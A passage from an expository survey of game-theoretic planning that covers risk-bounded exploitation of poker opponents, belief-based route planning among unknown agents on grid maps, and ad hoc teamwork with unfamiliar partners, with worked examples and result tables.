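5. It computes the best response to its own new strategy. The result, which Li and Huang call a certificate, is the most that any opponent can expect to win from it above the game value. If the certificate is within the budget, the agent plays the strategy. Otherwise she discards it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, and it holds even against an opponent who knows the agent's strategy. Li and Huang describe CS-RNR as the first exploitation method whose guarantee comes from such a check, but the algorithm that Jeary and Turrini adapted from Ganzfried and Sandholm also computes the exploitability of its best response before playing it. CS-RNR is new in combining the check with statistical tests and a fixed budget, which lets the agent start exploiting the opponent without waiting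 for gifts.

Li and Huang tested it over 800 hands with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Half of the 24 opponents made one or two blunders, and the other half were diffuse, deviating slightly from equilibrium play in many situations. The table shows the average gain above the game value in the last fifth of the hands, and the exploitability of the riskiest strategy each method played.

| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
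|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | Not computed |
| Pinned response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Perfect exploiter | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The yes-or-no gate tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of the hands and plays a full best response once the tests have clearly made money. It never switched to the best response against the diffuse opponents, and it lost money to three opponents because it kept testing them indefinitely. The simple mixture plays a best response to the model in half of the hands and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. It earned more than any other practical method but took nearly 14 times the permitted risk.

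CS-RNR's advantage over the fixed pin is small. The fixed pin also stayed within the risk limit, but only by luck, since p = 0.7 exceeded the limit by 65% on a smaller set of opponents. Almost all of its gain came from opponents' blunders. It earned 0.370 a hand against opponents who blundered and 0.017 against the diffuse ones. CS-RNR earned less than a fifth of what a perfect exploiter would have won.

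The certificate limited losses against opponents who adapt. Against an opponent that played the best response to every strategy the agent adopted, CS-RNR lost at most 0.063 chips a hand in expectation, exactly the limit its certificate set, while the same program without a budget lost 1.79 on average. Against the opponent who first faked a weakness, CS-RNR lost 0.009 a hand. Losses within the budget can still add up, since 0.15 chips a hand over 800 hands is 120 chips.

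Detection is slower than certification. It takes about a thousand observations to detect that an opponent makes a move 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 for each group of decisions. In a separate test with a detector better suited to long matches, CS-RNR confirmed weaknesses in 1 of the 12 diffuse opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. Two of the seven still cost it a little money overall. CS-RNR can also miss large mistakes. In a version of Leduc with five ranks, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter, but in situations so rare that CS-RNR confirmed none of them in 800 hands and gained nothing.

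Computing the certificate takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, while computing the response takes more than 6 seconds. But the certificate requires a pass through the entire game, which is impossible in full-scale Texas hold'em. Li and Huang leave open how to certify strategies there.

### A budget for the whole session

In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the agent one budget for an entire session. She starts from a fixed strategy, the anchor, and pays for every departure from it. The price at each decision is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her strategy π and the anchor π₀,

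D = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

which is zero if the two are the same and grows as they diverge. Once she has spent the budget, she plays the anchor for the rest of the session.

If the anchor in rock-paper-scissors is equal mixing, the cautious mixture with an exploitability of 0.1 uses about 0.03 of the risk budget per round, or about 0.3 over ten rounds. Hu and colleagues prove that, with a budget B and a session total between −U and U, the agent's expected total against any given opponent differs from the anchor's by at most U√(2B). With U = 10 and B = 0.3, this bound is nearly 8 points, although the cautious mixture can lose at most 1 in expectation. The bound is relative to the anchor, so if the anchor is exploitable, the agent may lose that amount on top of the bound.

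Before each decision, the program estimates how likely the departure is to lose money and how much the agent might earn later with the budget she would spend now. To test the second estimate, Hu and colleagues set up sessions with many small opportunities early on and a few large ones later. SafeAdapt-Poker still had enough budget for 78% of the large ones, compared with 63% for a version that ignored later earnings. The program also compares the opponent's recent moves with his long-term record. If they differ too much, it returns to the anchor without refilling the budget.

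In Leduc poker, Hu and colleagues measured how much each method changed the anchor's results against weak opponents and against its worst opponent. They also counted how many hands each method needed to become profitable again after an opponent changed his play.

| Method | Change against weak opponents | Change against the worst opponent | Hands to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | +0.110 | −0.185 | 44.6 |
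| SES | +0.056 | −0.035 | 19.4 |
| OX-Search | +0.059 | −0.030 | 16.1 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.072 | −0.013 | 8.9 |

Without the session budget, the program gained 0.104 against weak opponents but lost 0.092 against the worst one. The budget removed most of that loss but also reduced the gain by about a third. Against an opponent who baited them and then switched strategy, SafeAdapt-Poker recovered in about 12 hands and OX-Search in about 23.

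OX-Search was more than twice as exploitable as the anchor in these tests, even though its theorem rules out any increase over its blueprint. The theorem assumes the program meets its safety conditions exactly, so approximate solutions may explain the difference. SafeAdapt-Poker was also more exploitable than the anchor (0.026 versus 0.016). Its session budget restricts how far the agent can depart from the anchor, while CS-RNR's certificate directly limits what an opponent can win.

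### Three or more players

All these guarantees refer to the game value or to the worst that one opponent can do. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a game value.

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of the others 1 point. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone tosses a fair coin, everyone averages zero and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other two always show heads, an agent who tosses a coin is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round. This can happen even if the others don't know they are playing alike. If they coordinate by randomly choosing one side for both to show, she loses an average of 1 point a round whatever she does.

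A certificate would therefore have to cover everything the others could do together. Jeary and Turrini suggest extending their method to such games by setting the agent's floor at the worst-case payoff of her starting strategy. They note that researchers don't agree on which strategy is optimal even in very small games with several players, so the choice of starting strategy is also unsettled. In the coin game, an agent who starts by tossing a coin would have a floor of −1 a round, one point below what she earns when the others toss coins too.

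## Route planning among strangers

As in the three-player coin game, an agent on a road full of strangers has no game value to fall back on, but most of the others only want to reach their destinations.

Zhu and Lin model this situation as a game on a grid map. Each agent starts in one cell and has a goal in another. At every step, all the agents simultaneously move to a neighbouring cell or stay where they are. The planner controls one agent. She knows the map and sees everybody's position, but doesn't know where the others are going or how they choose their moves. She earns a reward for reaching her goal and receives a penalty if she hits another agent or is hit by one. The operator of a warehouse fleet has an easier task, because he can compute collision-free paths for all his robots and make them follow those paths. The planner shares the map with up to 49 other agents, none of whom has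 agreed to any plan.

### Working out where the others are going

A type here stands for one possible destination. When an opponent makes move a in state S, the agent revises her belief b in every type k:

b′(k) = (π_k(a | S) · b(k))^(1/β) / Σ_l (π_l(a | S) · b(l))^(1/β)

Here π_k(a | S) is the probability that type k chooses move a given S. With β = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A smaller β exaggerates the differences between types, and as β approaches 0 the most likely type gets all the probability.

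The agent's belief about the opponent's goal changes fast. On the 18 by 18 map, Zhu and Lin assume that a type takes a random step only 0.008% of the time. If that step is equally likely to lead to any of four neighbouring cells, a move that a type would make only at random has a probability of 0.00002 under that type. Observing the move cuts the type's odds against a type that would normally make it by a factor of about 50,000, so a single step all but eliminates every goal for which the opponent should have moved differently.

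The others' types are a part of the state that the agent cannot see, so her problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. AI researchers took techniques for such problems from operations research, notably Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. In the routing game, the full state consists of the positions and the types, and she observes only the positions. Her belief sums up everything she has learned from past moves, so the positions and the belief together are all she needs to choose well. The value of her best plan satisfies

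V(S, b) = max_a E[ R + γ V(S′, b′) ]

where R is the reward for this step, γ the discount factor, S′ the next positions and b′ the revised belief. The expectation runs over the types, weighted by b, and the moves those types would make.

In this equation, V(S′, b′) already includes the value of information, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier count separately. A move that reveals more leads to beliefs from which the agent can choose better, so the equation has no separate bonus for exploring.

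### Four choices at a junction

A driver waits at a junction while another car approaches. The other driver either yields or doesn't, with a probability of 0.5 each, and the discount factor is 0.95. She has four options:

- **Go.** She gains 10 if he yields and loses 30 if he doesn't.
- **Take a detour.** She gains 2.
- **Edge forward.** This costs 1 and shows her which type he is.
- **Wait.** This costs nothing and shows her nothing.

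Going or taking the detour ends the game. If she knew his type, she would gain 10 or 2, an average of 6. Edging forward is therefore worth −1 + 0.95 × 6 = 4.7. The detour is worth 2 and going at once is worth −10, so an exact planner edges forward.

It is not always worthwhile for a driver to edge forward to test whether the other driver will yield. If the other driver yields with probability p, edging forward is worth 0.9 + 7.6p to her. She does better to take the detour straight away when p is below about 14%, and to go without testing when p is above about 95%.

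Exact planning soon requires too much computation, and two common shortcuts fail at this junction in different ways. In the first, fixed-belief planning, the agent plans as if she would never learn anything more. She expects to take the detour whatever she does first, so edging forward is worth only −1 + 0.95 × 2 = 0.9, and she takes the detour now.

The second shortcut is QMDP, which Zhu and Lin trace to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The agent calculates each action's value against each type as if she knew the type, then averages these values, weighted by her belief. Against a driver who yields, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because she would go in the next round. Against the other type, it is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The average is 5.7, more than for any other action, so she waits. Waiting reveals nothing about the driver's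 type, so the values are the same in the next round and she waits forever.

| Method | Go | Detour | Edge forward | Wait | What she does | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | −10 | 2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | Edges forward | 4.7 |
| Fixed belief | −10 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | Takes the detour | 2 |
| QMDP | −10 | 2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | Waits for ever | 0 |

QMDP in effect assumes that the agent will know the other driver's type after her next move, whatever that move is. Sometimes this is nearly true. If the other driver revealed his type within one round while she waited, waiting would be worth 5.7, and QMDP would be right. Even then, a fixed-belief planner would take the detour.

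### Three layers of lookahead

Zhu and Lin place these methods in one framework. The agent searches a tree of possible futures that starts from the present positions and belief. The tree has three layers:

1. For the first n levels, she revises her belief after every imagined move.
2. For the next m levels, she keeps the belief she had at the end of the first layer.
3. At the bottom, she estimates the value of each position with some quick rule, or heuristic.

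These planning methods differ in n, the number of levels for which the agent revises her belief, and m, the number of levels after that for which she holds it fixed, before a heuristic estimates the remaining value. In exact planning, n is infinite. In fixed-belief planning, n is zero and m is infinite. In QMDP, both are zero and the heuristic is its average over types. Other choices of n and m give new methods. For example, an agent can revise her belief for one level and then plan with a fixed belief to the end. This is enough at the junction, because revising it once lets her account for what edging forward would reveal.

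With a discount factor of 0.95, each extra level of search multiplies the largest possible error from the estimates at the bottom of the tree by 0.95, so halving that error takes 14 levels. A few levels may not correct a bad heuristic. If the driver at the junction uses QMDP's values at the bottom of the tree, waiting for n rounds appears to be worth 0.95ⁿ × 5.7. That stays above 4.7 until n reaches 4, so she still waits forever with one, two or three levels of search.

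Computation rises steeply with search depth. A full level of the tree has to cover every combination of the agents' moves, and the map with 20 agents has about 10¹⁴ such combinations in each state. QMDP avoids the tree but must solve one decision problem for every combination of the opponents' types, which would mean about 10⁴⁴ problems for 19 opponents with 218 possible types each.

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes an older method for the same problem, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), as a best response to a list of types that the user supplies. Each type is a program that takes the whole history of play and returns probabilities for the next move. The list can therefore include automata such as tit-for-tat and opponents who learn, whereas Zhu and Lin's types react only to the present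 positions.

In this version of HBA, the agent calculates her belief from the actual moves so far and keeps it fixed throughout the lookahead, so at the junction she would take the detour. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, restate the method with a belief that changes along each imagined history. With that change she edges forward. They point out that HBA then needs no separate rule for exploring, provided that the list of types contains the opponent's true type and the lookahead is deep enough to show how the information could be used. If either condition fails, deliberate exploration may still be useful.

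### When to draw the opponent's type

Monte Carlo tree search samples the tree instead of searching all of it. In each simulation, the program plays out one possible future from the present position, picking the agent's moves with a rule like UCB1 and drawing the other agents' moves from the model. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it estimates that position's value and updates the average value of every move that led there. After the simulations, the agent makes the move with the highest average value or the one the search tried most often.

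The agent does all this trying out inside the computer, where it takes only computing time. Whether the agent also explores on the road depends on when the program draws the opponent's type.

The program can draw one type at the start of each simulation and keep it to the end. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, use this method for an agent who does not know how her environment works, so each draw is a complete model of the environment. At the junction, half of the simulations contain a driver who yields. After the agent edges forward, the tree branches on whether the other car brakes or keeps coming. Only simulations with a yielding driver enter the braking branch, so going earns an average of 10 there. After she waits, both kinds of simulation stay in the same branch, and going still averages −10. Because the tree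 sorts the types by what she would see, the program never has to apply Bayes' rule inside it. With enough simulations she edges forward, and Guez and colleagues prove that the method converges to the plan that is best on average given the agent's beliefs.

A program can also draw a new type at every step of a simulation, as in *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, a 2026 paper on pursuit and evasion in orbit.

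The paper's pursuing spacecraft assumes at each step that the evader is equally likely to coast or flee, whatever the evader did before. If the evader's type changes at every step, the pursuer can't learn anything from its past moves, so this amounts to fixed-belief planning. An agent that planned this way would take the detour at the junction.

A third option is to draw one type before each real move and use it in every simulation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a planner for language-model agents that does this in repeated games. The method resembles Thompson sampling, and a wrong draw in a repeated game often does little more harm than one bad round. At the junction, the agent draws a yielding driver half the time and goes, which earns −10 on average because her draw is independent of the real driver's type. Otherwise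 she takes the detour and earns 2. Her average is −4, which is worse than never moving.

*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) extends the first option to agents that cannot see everything. Before planning, the program plays the listed strategies against one another and records the payoffs. Each simulation then starts from one guess at the state of the world, the other agents' types and what those agents have seen so far. The program uses the recorded payoffs to decide which moves to try first, favouring strategies that do well against the guessed types. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 moves ahead, compared with about 5 for the best earlier method.

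Schwartz and colleagues tested the program on problems with up to four agents and 10¹⁴ states, including a driving task on a grid. It beat the earlier method on every problem. In two environments it did as well as an agent that knew the opponent's type and used the best listed reply. The other agents always followed one of the strategies on the program's list, so the program wasn't tested against strangers who do something else.

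### Thirteen planners on five maps

Zhu and Lin compare 13 planners on maps of increasing size.

| Map | Agents | Types per opponent | States | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 30 | 930 | 32 |
| 12 × 12 | 2 | 85 | 7,310 | 48 |
| 12 × 12 | 4 | 85 | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 48 |
| 18 × 18 | 20 | 218 | 6.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 144 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 818 | 4.6 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 256 |

Exact planning and QMDP are not among the 13 because they are too slow for repeated tests. Zhu and Lin ran them on a 3 by 3 map with one opponent, where the exact planner reached its goal in 5 steps, QMDP in 6 and fixed-belief planning in 7. Computing the exact plan took about two hours, while QMDP took 0.4 seconds.

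The simplest of the 13 planners takes the shortest path and ignores everyone else. Two solve the fixed-belief problem, either once at the start or again after every move with an updated belief. Three use a neural network that learned to choose moves from the positions and the belief, and one of these adds a tree search. Two others guess the opponents' goals, compute collision-free paths for everyone and follow their own path, either once or with replanning. Such a set of paths is close to an equilibrium, since no agent could shorten its path much without a collision. Three tree searches, two of them Monte Carlo methods, use the same paths as a heuristic and give a position a higher value when the paths from it are better.

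The last two are safe agents. A safe agent rules out every move that another agent could turn into a collision at the next step, then takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal. It keeps no beliefs about the others' goals. If another agent stops on its only shortest path and stays there, the safe agent waits forever, because stepping aside would take it away from its goal. The enhanced safe agent treats a neighbour that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and plans a route around it.

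Each planner faced three groups of opponents. The goal-directed group consisted of agents that took their shortest path regardless of others, agents that sometimes moved at random, and safe agents. Hostile agents headed for the controlled agent some of the time and for their own goals otherwise. In the self-play group, every agent ran the same planner.

The score is the average number of steps to the goal, with a collision counted as the full step limit. On the largest map, the shortest path averages about 23 steps and a collision counts as 256. A planner that collides in a tenth of its runs and otherwise takes 23 steps scores 46.3, which is worse than taking 45 steps every time without colliding.

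| Agents | Opponents | Ignores the others | Safe agent | Enhanced safe agent | Best tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (8 × 8) | Goal-directed | 7.3 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 (8 × 8) | Hostile | 12.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | Goal-directed | 13.4 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 4 | Hostile | 20.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| 20 | Goal-directed | 88.5 | 73.9 | 35.5 | 56.0 |
| 20 | Hostile | 96.3 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 64.0 |
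| 50 | Goal-directed | 182.0 | 111.8 | 74.6 | 119.3 |
| 50 | Hostile | 193.7 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 132.9 |

Planning with beliefs works on the small maps. Against one goal-directed opponent on the 8 by 8 map, the fixed-belief planner averaged 6.6 steps when it planned once and 4.8 when it updated its belief and replanned after each move, which is about as good as the best tree search. On the two largest maps, the enhanced safe agent did far better than any tree search against goal-directed opponents, and both safe agents did so against hostile ones. On the 50-agent map, with 500 runs per planner, the gaps of 45 and 53 steps are too large to be due to chance.

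The scores also allow a rough estimate of how often the planners failed. If successful runs against goal-directed opponents on the largest map averaged 23 steps, the enhanced safe agent failed in about 22% of runs and the best tree search in about 41%. Both estimates would be lower if successful runs took longer. The score doesn't distinguish a car that crashed from one that was still stuck when time ran out. Zhu and Lin report that safe agents tend to have longer paths and fewer collisions, so a score with a smaller collision penalty would favour them less.

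### Why caution beat search

The tree searches could barely look ahead on the largest map. The Monte Carlo planners ran 100 simulations per move, but the 50 agents can combine their moves in about 10³⁵ ways. Early in a trip, almost every simulation produces a combination that is new to the tree, so the search hardly gets past the next step. The safe agent also looks about one step ahead, but it checks every collision that could happen there, while the tree search checks only a sample.

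Suppose a move carries a 2% risk of collision. If the program spreads its 100 simulations evenly over five moves, it tries this one 20 times, and two times out of three none of those simulations ends in a collision. A driver who takes such a risk at each of 25 steps has a 40% chance of a crash. Even when the tree search finds a collision, the penalty is finite, so a shorter route can outweigh it. The safe agent never takes an avoidable risk of this kind, however much shorter the route would be.

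More simulations would help, but they are slow. With 20 agents, the Monte Carlo planners took between 17 and 32 seconds per move on a small desktop computer, while the safe agent took 0.005 seconds. The results therefore show which planner is best when computing time is limited, but give little evidence of how well a much faster search could do. In one of Zhu and Lin's case studies with four agents, the Monte Carlo planner went round a group of blocking agents early, while the safe agent got stuck and the enhanced one had to wait until the others stopped moving.

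The safe agent has another advantage against hostile opponents, because their chasing misleads any planner that tries to infer their goals. On the largest map, the planner that followed equilibrium paths averaged 182 steps with its initial belief and 188 when it updated that belief. The plain safe agent did better against hostile opponents than against goal-directed ones, probably because chasers keep moving, while goal-directed agents stop and block the way once they reach their goals.

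The enhanced agent's extra rule removes that weakness, but agents take longer when all of them use it. Fifty plain safe agents together averaged 77 steps, while 50 enhanced agents averaged 209. The rule assumes that an agent who stands still has arrived, but in a crowd of cautious agents many are only waiting for one another. The enhanced agents probably took longer because they stopped guarding against neighbours who were about to move.

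Planners that followed equilibrium paths did no better in a crowd. In self-play with 20 agents, every run of these planners got the worst possible score, the maximum of 144. Each agent had computed paths on which all the agents would avoid each other, but it had guessed the others' goals, so the paths that different agents computed were presumably incompatible.

### Strangers who don't fit the list

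In Zhu and Lin's experiments, the controlled agent expects to learn the same amount whichever way she moves, because she sees every step her opponent takes and each type follows a shortest path to its goal whatever she does. Zhu and Lin describe "probing actions", with which an agent learns about the others without giving up any future reward. In their example, she steps down along her own shortest path while an opponent makes a move that shows that his goal lies in the lower part of the map, so she turns left at the next step. The experiments thus test how well planners use information they would get anyway. To test whether a planner would accept a loss to gain information, as the driver who edges forward does, the list of types would have to include some that respond to the controlled agent's position.

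Each listed type also contains only one path to its goal, though a grid usually has several equally short paths between two cells. Suppose an opponent wants to reach a cell three steps up and three to the right, and the type for that goal goes right first. If he goes up first, the agent's belief in his true goal falls by a factor of about 50,000 relative to a goal straight above him, even though he is on a shortest path to his true goal.

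The agent takes longer to recognise an opponent's goal when the opponent changes it. If he takes ten steps that fit his old goal and not his new one, he has to take about ten steps that fit only the new goal before the agent's belief favours it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy address this by adding up the probabilities that a type gave to recent moves instead of multiplying the probabilities of all moves. A type's probability can then recover quickly after a run of wrong predictions, although the sum need not settle on the right type when the opponent never changes. In a foraging game on an 8 by 8 grid, where the other player changed type every 10 to 20 steps, their agent did as well as one that was always told the correct type.

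Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA on people, which Zhu and Lin did not do with their planners. At a science exhibition, 427 visitors played 20 rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors, some of them against HBA. These games have only two or three moves and no map. HBA assumed that people switch between the few simple habits on its list. In rock-paper-scissors it won significantly more often than the visitors did, and in the prisoner's dilemma the two players together scored more than in games with another learning algorithm.

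The grid leaves out most of what makes driving hard. All the agents can see each other, each move has exactly the expected effect, and an agent can stop instantly between steps. The safe agent's rule depends on instant stopping because it covers only the next step. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about two seconds to stop even under hard braking, so a driver who wanted the same protection would have to rule out every collision that any other car could cause within those two seconds. In dense traffic, often no move would meet that requirement.

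## Joining teammates whose habits are unknown

Agents in ad hoc teamwork share a goal, unlike the cars on Zhu and Lin's map, but they have had no chance to agree on how to reach it. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of strangers in a park who run to help an injured cyclist. They don't know who has a phone or can give first aid, and they don't all speak the same language.

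Stone and colleagues propose a test for an agent that is meant to join unfamiliar teammates. The tester takes a team that can do the task, replaces a randomly chosen member with the new agent and records the team's score. The agent that scores best over many tasks and teams is the best ad hoc teammate. The agent's designer can't change the other members. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still lists this restriction among the field's key assumptions, along with no prior coordination and teammates who are willing to collaborate.

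When teammates share the same interests, a failed test of a partner's habits hurts the whole team. The agent can never gain from a test at its partner's expense, as a lone defector does in the prisoner's dilemma. But it can trust the result more, because its partner has no motive to deceive it. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with games in which an agent must consider how opponents could exploit its behaviour.

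### Two conventions

Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor every day. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and the team scores 1. Otherwise they block each other and it scores 0. If the partner always keeps left, the agent can learn all she needs from one failed round and then copy his previous move.

In a lever-matching game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned that mirroring the other player was a natural rule, and that another model would probably choose it too. With two options, mirroring fails if both players do it, because they swap choices after every failure and never match.

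They can escape by changing sides at random. If the agent changes sides after a failure with probability p, a partner who never moves will match her in the next round with probability p. A partner who follows the same rule will match her with probability 2p(1 − p), because exactly one of them has to change. The table gives the average number of failed rounds once they have blocked each other, counting the first.

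| Probability of changing sides | Partner never changes | Partner follows the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | They never pass |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

If she tosses a coin, she loses one extra round on average with a fixed partner, but she avoids the risk of failing endlessly with one who adapts as she does.

### Exploring on a partner's behalf

An agent who knows the best action may have reason to take a worse one, because her partner can learn from the result. Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, describe an old robot that collects cans on two beaches. It always goes to the beach with the highest average so far, and nobody can reprogram it. A new robot knows the true averages and can also reach a third, better beach. The robots take turns, and each sees how many cans the other brings back.

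Suppose the best beach yields 10 cans a trip on average, the middle one 9 and the poor one 5. The old robot has visited each of its two beaches once, and found 6 cans on the middle beach and 7 on the poor one, so it is about to return to the poor one. Each robot has one trip left. If the new robot goes to the best beach, the team expects 10 + 5 = 15 cans. If it goes to the middle beach and finds more than 8, the average there rises above 7 and the old robot goes there too. When this happens with probability η, the team expects

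9 + 9η + 5(1 − η) = 14 + 4η

so teaching is worthwhile if η is above a quarter.

Stone and Kraus prove that the new robot should never visit the poor beach, even to show how bad it is. The new robot also should not teach if the old robot already prefers the middle beach or hasn't tried one of its beaches yet, since the old robot will try that beach anyway.

Whether the new robot should teach depends on how many rounds are left and on how many trips the old robot has made to each beach, as well as on its average there. Suppose each beach yields either one can or none, and the chances of a can are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16. With one round left, teaching loses 0.1 cans on average and gains at most 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.16) = 0.096, so it is never worthwhile. With four rounds left, teaching is worthwhile if the old robot has found a can on two of six trips to the middle beach and two of five to the poor one.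 It is not worthwhile if the old robot has instead found a can on one of three trips to the middle beach, with the same record at the poor one, even though its averages are the same.

Extra time can also make teaching less useful, because the old robot may discover its mistake itself. In one case with 15 rounds left, Stone and Kraus computed the best action in 81,600 possible situations, and teaching was best in only 1,300. These calculations assume that the teacher knows the old robot's rule, which an agent joining strangers would have to find out first.

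### A library of past teammates

PLASTIC, a method by Barrett and colleagues, uses experience with earlier teammates. In one version, the agent learns a model of how each past teammate behaves, keeps a belief about which models fit its present teammates, and plans by tree search. In the other, it learns a complete policy for playing with each past team and follows the policy for the past team most like its present one.

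PLASTIC updates its belief more cautiously than Bayes' rule does. Suppose a teammate has five possible moves. Model A names one move with certainty each time and is right 19 times in 20, while model B always gives each move a probability of 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, A's single mistake cuts its probability to zero, which leaves the useless model B. PLASTIC instead multiplies a model's weight by

1 − η(1 − P)

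where P is the probability the model gave to the observed move and η is at most 0.5. (This η has nothing to do with the robots' beaches.) With η = 0.1, A's weight falls to 0.9 of its starting value and B's to 0.19. The agent still favours A by nearly five to one, but it also takes longer to drop models that really are bad.

Barrett and colleagues tested the modelling version in a pursuit game, in which four predators try to capture a prey on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent replaced one predator in teams that students had written for a class. It planned well, but with only four hand-written models, none of which described these teams. Its team captured the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the fourth predator imitated its weak teammates. The agent also beat imitation when it had learned its models by watching 28 other student teams for 50,000 steps each.

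In simulated robot soccer, the agent learned a policy for each of seven teams over 100,000 practice episodes, then joined attackers from those teams. After five episodes with a new team, it ranked the right team first 90% of the time. With three teammates against five defenders, from the third episode on, it scored significantly more often than an agent with a single policy trained on all the teams. A bandit algorithm that judged the seven policies only by whether the attack succeeded took about 12,000 episodes to overtake the single policy. The bandit was slower because it learned from one noisy result per episode, while PLASTIC learned from every movement on the field. But the gains were small. The single policy scored in 35.0% of episodes, and the bandit reached 35.7% after about 20,000.

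The soccer test shows how quickly PLASTIC recognises a familiar team, because PLASTIC's library already held all seven teams. The pursuit game also tested the algorithm with unfamiliar teammates. The soccer agent never deliberately tests its teammates, but follows the most probable policy and learns from whatever they do.

### When beliefs become accurate

In the best case, the partner's true type is on the agent's list. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy justify HBA, the planner from the previous section, with a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which implies that in this case the agent's beliefs and expected payoffs eventually become correct.

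Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent gives to any sequence of moves is the average of the sequence's probabilities under each type, weighted by the types' initial probabilities. If the true type started with probability b, this average is at least b times the sequence's probability under the true type, so the true type's probability is at most 1/b times the agent's. With seven equally likely types, that factor is 7. This implies that the agent's probabilities can be wrong by ten percentage points or more on at most about 97 moves on average, in a game of any length.

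The argument assumes that the partner's type never changes, and it covers only the play that actually occurs. Several types may behave alike in everything the agent sees, so she cannot always identify the true one. For example, an agent who always cooperates predicts a punisher's moves perfectly without knowing that he would punish defection.

If the true type is missing, the belief settles on a wrong one. This does no harm if the best reply to that type also works well with the real partner. Albrecht and colleagues analyse when an agent can complete its task optimally with inaccurate types. They also add a statistical check on whether the types fit the observed moves, because the belief alone can't show this. Suppose the commuter at the junction gives way on 20 of 40 mornings. A type that gives way 30% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of doing so on at least 20 of them, so the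 driver should doubt her list of types.

Such a check can't find every error. Suppose the team scores 2 when both keep left in the corridor and 1 when both keep right. The pair have been keeping right, and the partner always copies the agent's previous move. If the agent's list contains only partners with fixed habits, she concludes that he always keeps right, so she keeps right too. His moves always fit this conclusion, and she never discovers that he would follow her to the left.

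### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning agent can do well with every kind of adaptive partner. This holds even for forgiving partners, with whom an agent that commits to one action for good will eventually earn the same average payoff from it, whatever happened before. As with policy regret, the agent's benchmark is the best fixed action, taking the partner's reactions into account.

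In their game, each player presses one of N buttons, and the team scores 1 if they match. The partner knows the agent's learning algorithm and picks a strategy to defeat it:

- **If she eventually settles on one button**, he presses buttons at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he reserves one button and presses it whenever she pressed it in the previous round. Otherwise he goes on pressing at random. He reserves the button that she was least likely to settle on, so she usually scores 1/N a round where she could have scored 1.
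- **If she never stops switching**, he works out how long she is likely to stay with her present button. He presses at random for that long and would match her from then on. She nearly always leaves first, so she again scores about 1/N, although staying with any button would have earned her 1.

Some algorithms settle in some games and keep switching in others. Combining the two strategies, Loftin and Oliehoek show that the partner can still cost any learner an average of nearly

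½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

a round. This is 0.32 with ten buttons and approaches one half as N grows. For algorithms of this mixed kind, no computer program may be able to carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed against every computable partner who forgives.

A less contrived partner can also cause trouble. Suppose he uses fictitious play, which means he plays the best reply to the agent's whole record of moves. If she has kept left for 1,000 rounds in the original corridor, where the two conventions are equally good, she has to keep right for another 1,000 rounds before he changes sides. A trial of any fixed length will be too short to make him switch once her record of keeping left is long enough.

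Learning becomes possible again if a trial of some fixed length gives a good estimate of what an action will earn in the long run, whatever the earlier play. Partners who react only to the agent's last few moves meet this condition. Under it, de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm tries each strategy for longer and longer periods and does as well in the long run as the best strategy on its list. Poland and Hutter's algorithm allows the necessary trial to lengthen, but more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds that root is only 10, while a partner who uses fictitious play may require a trial of thousands of rounds.

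### Rational partners and secret handshakes

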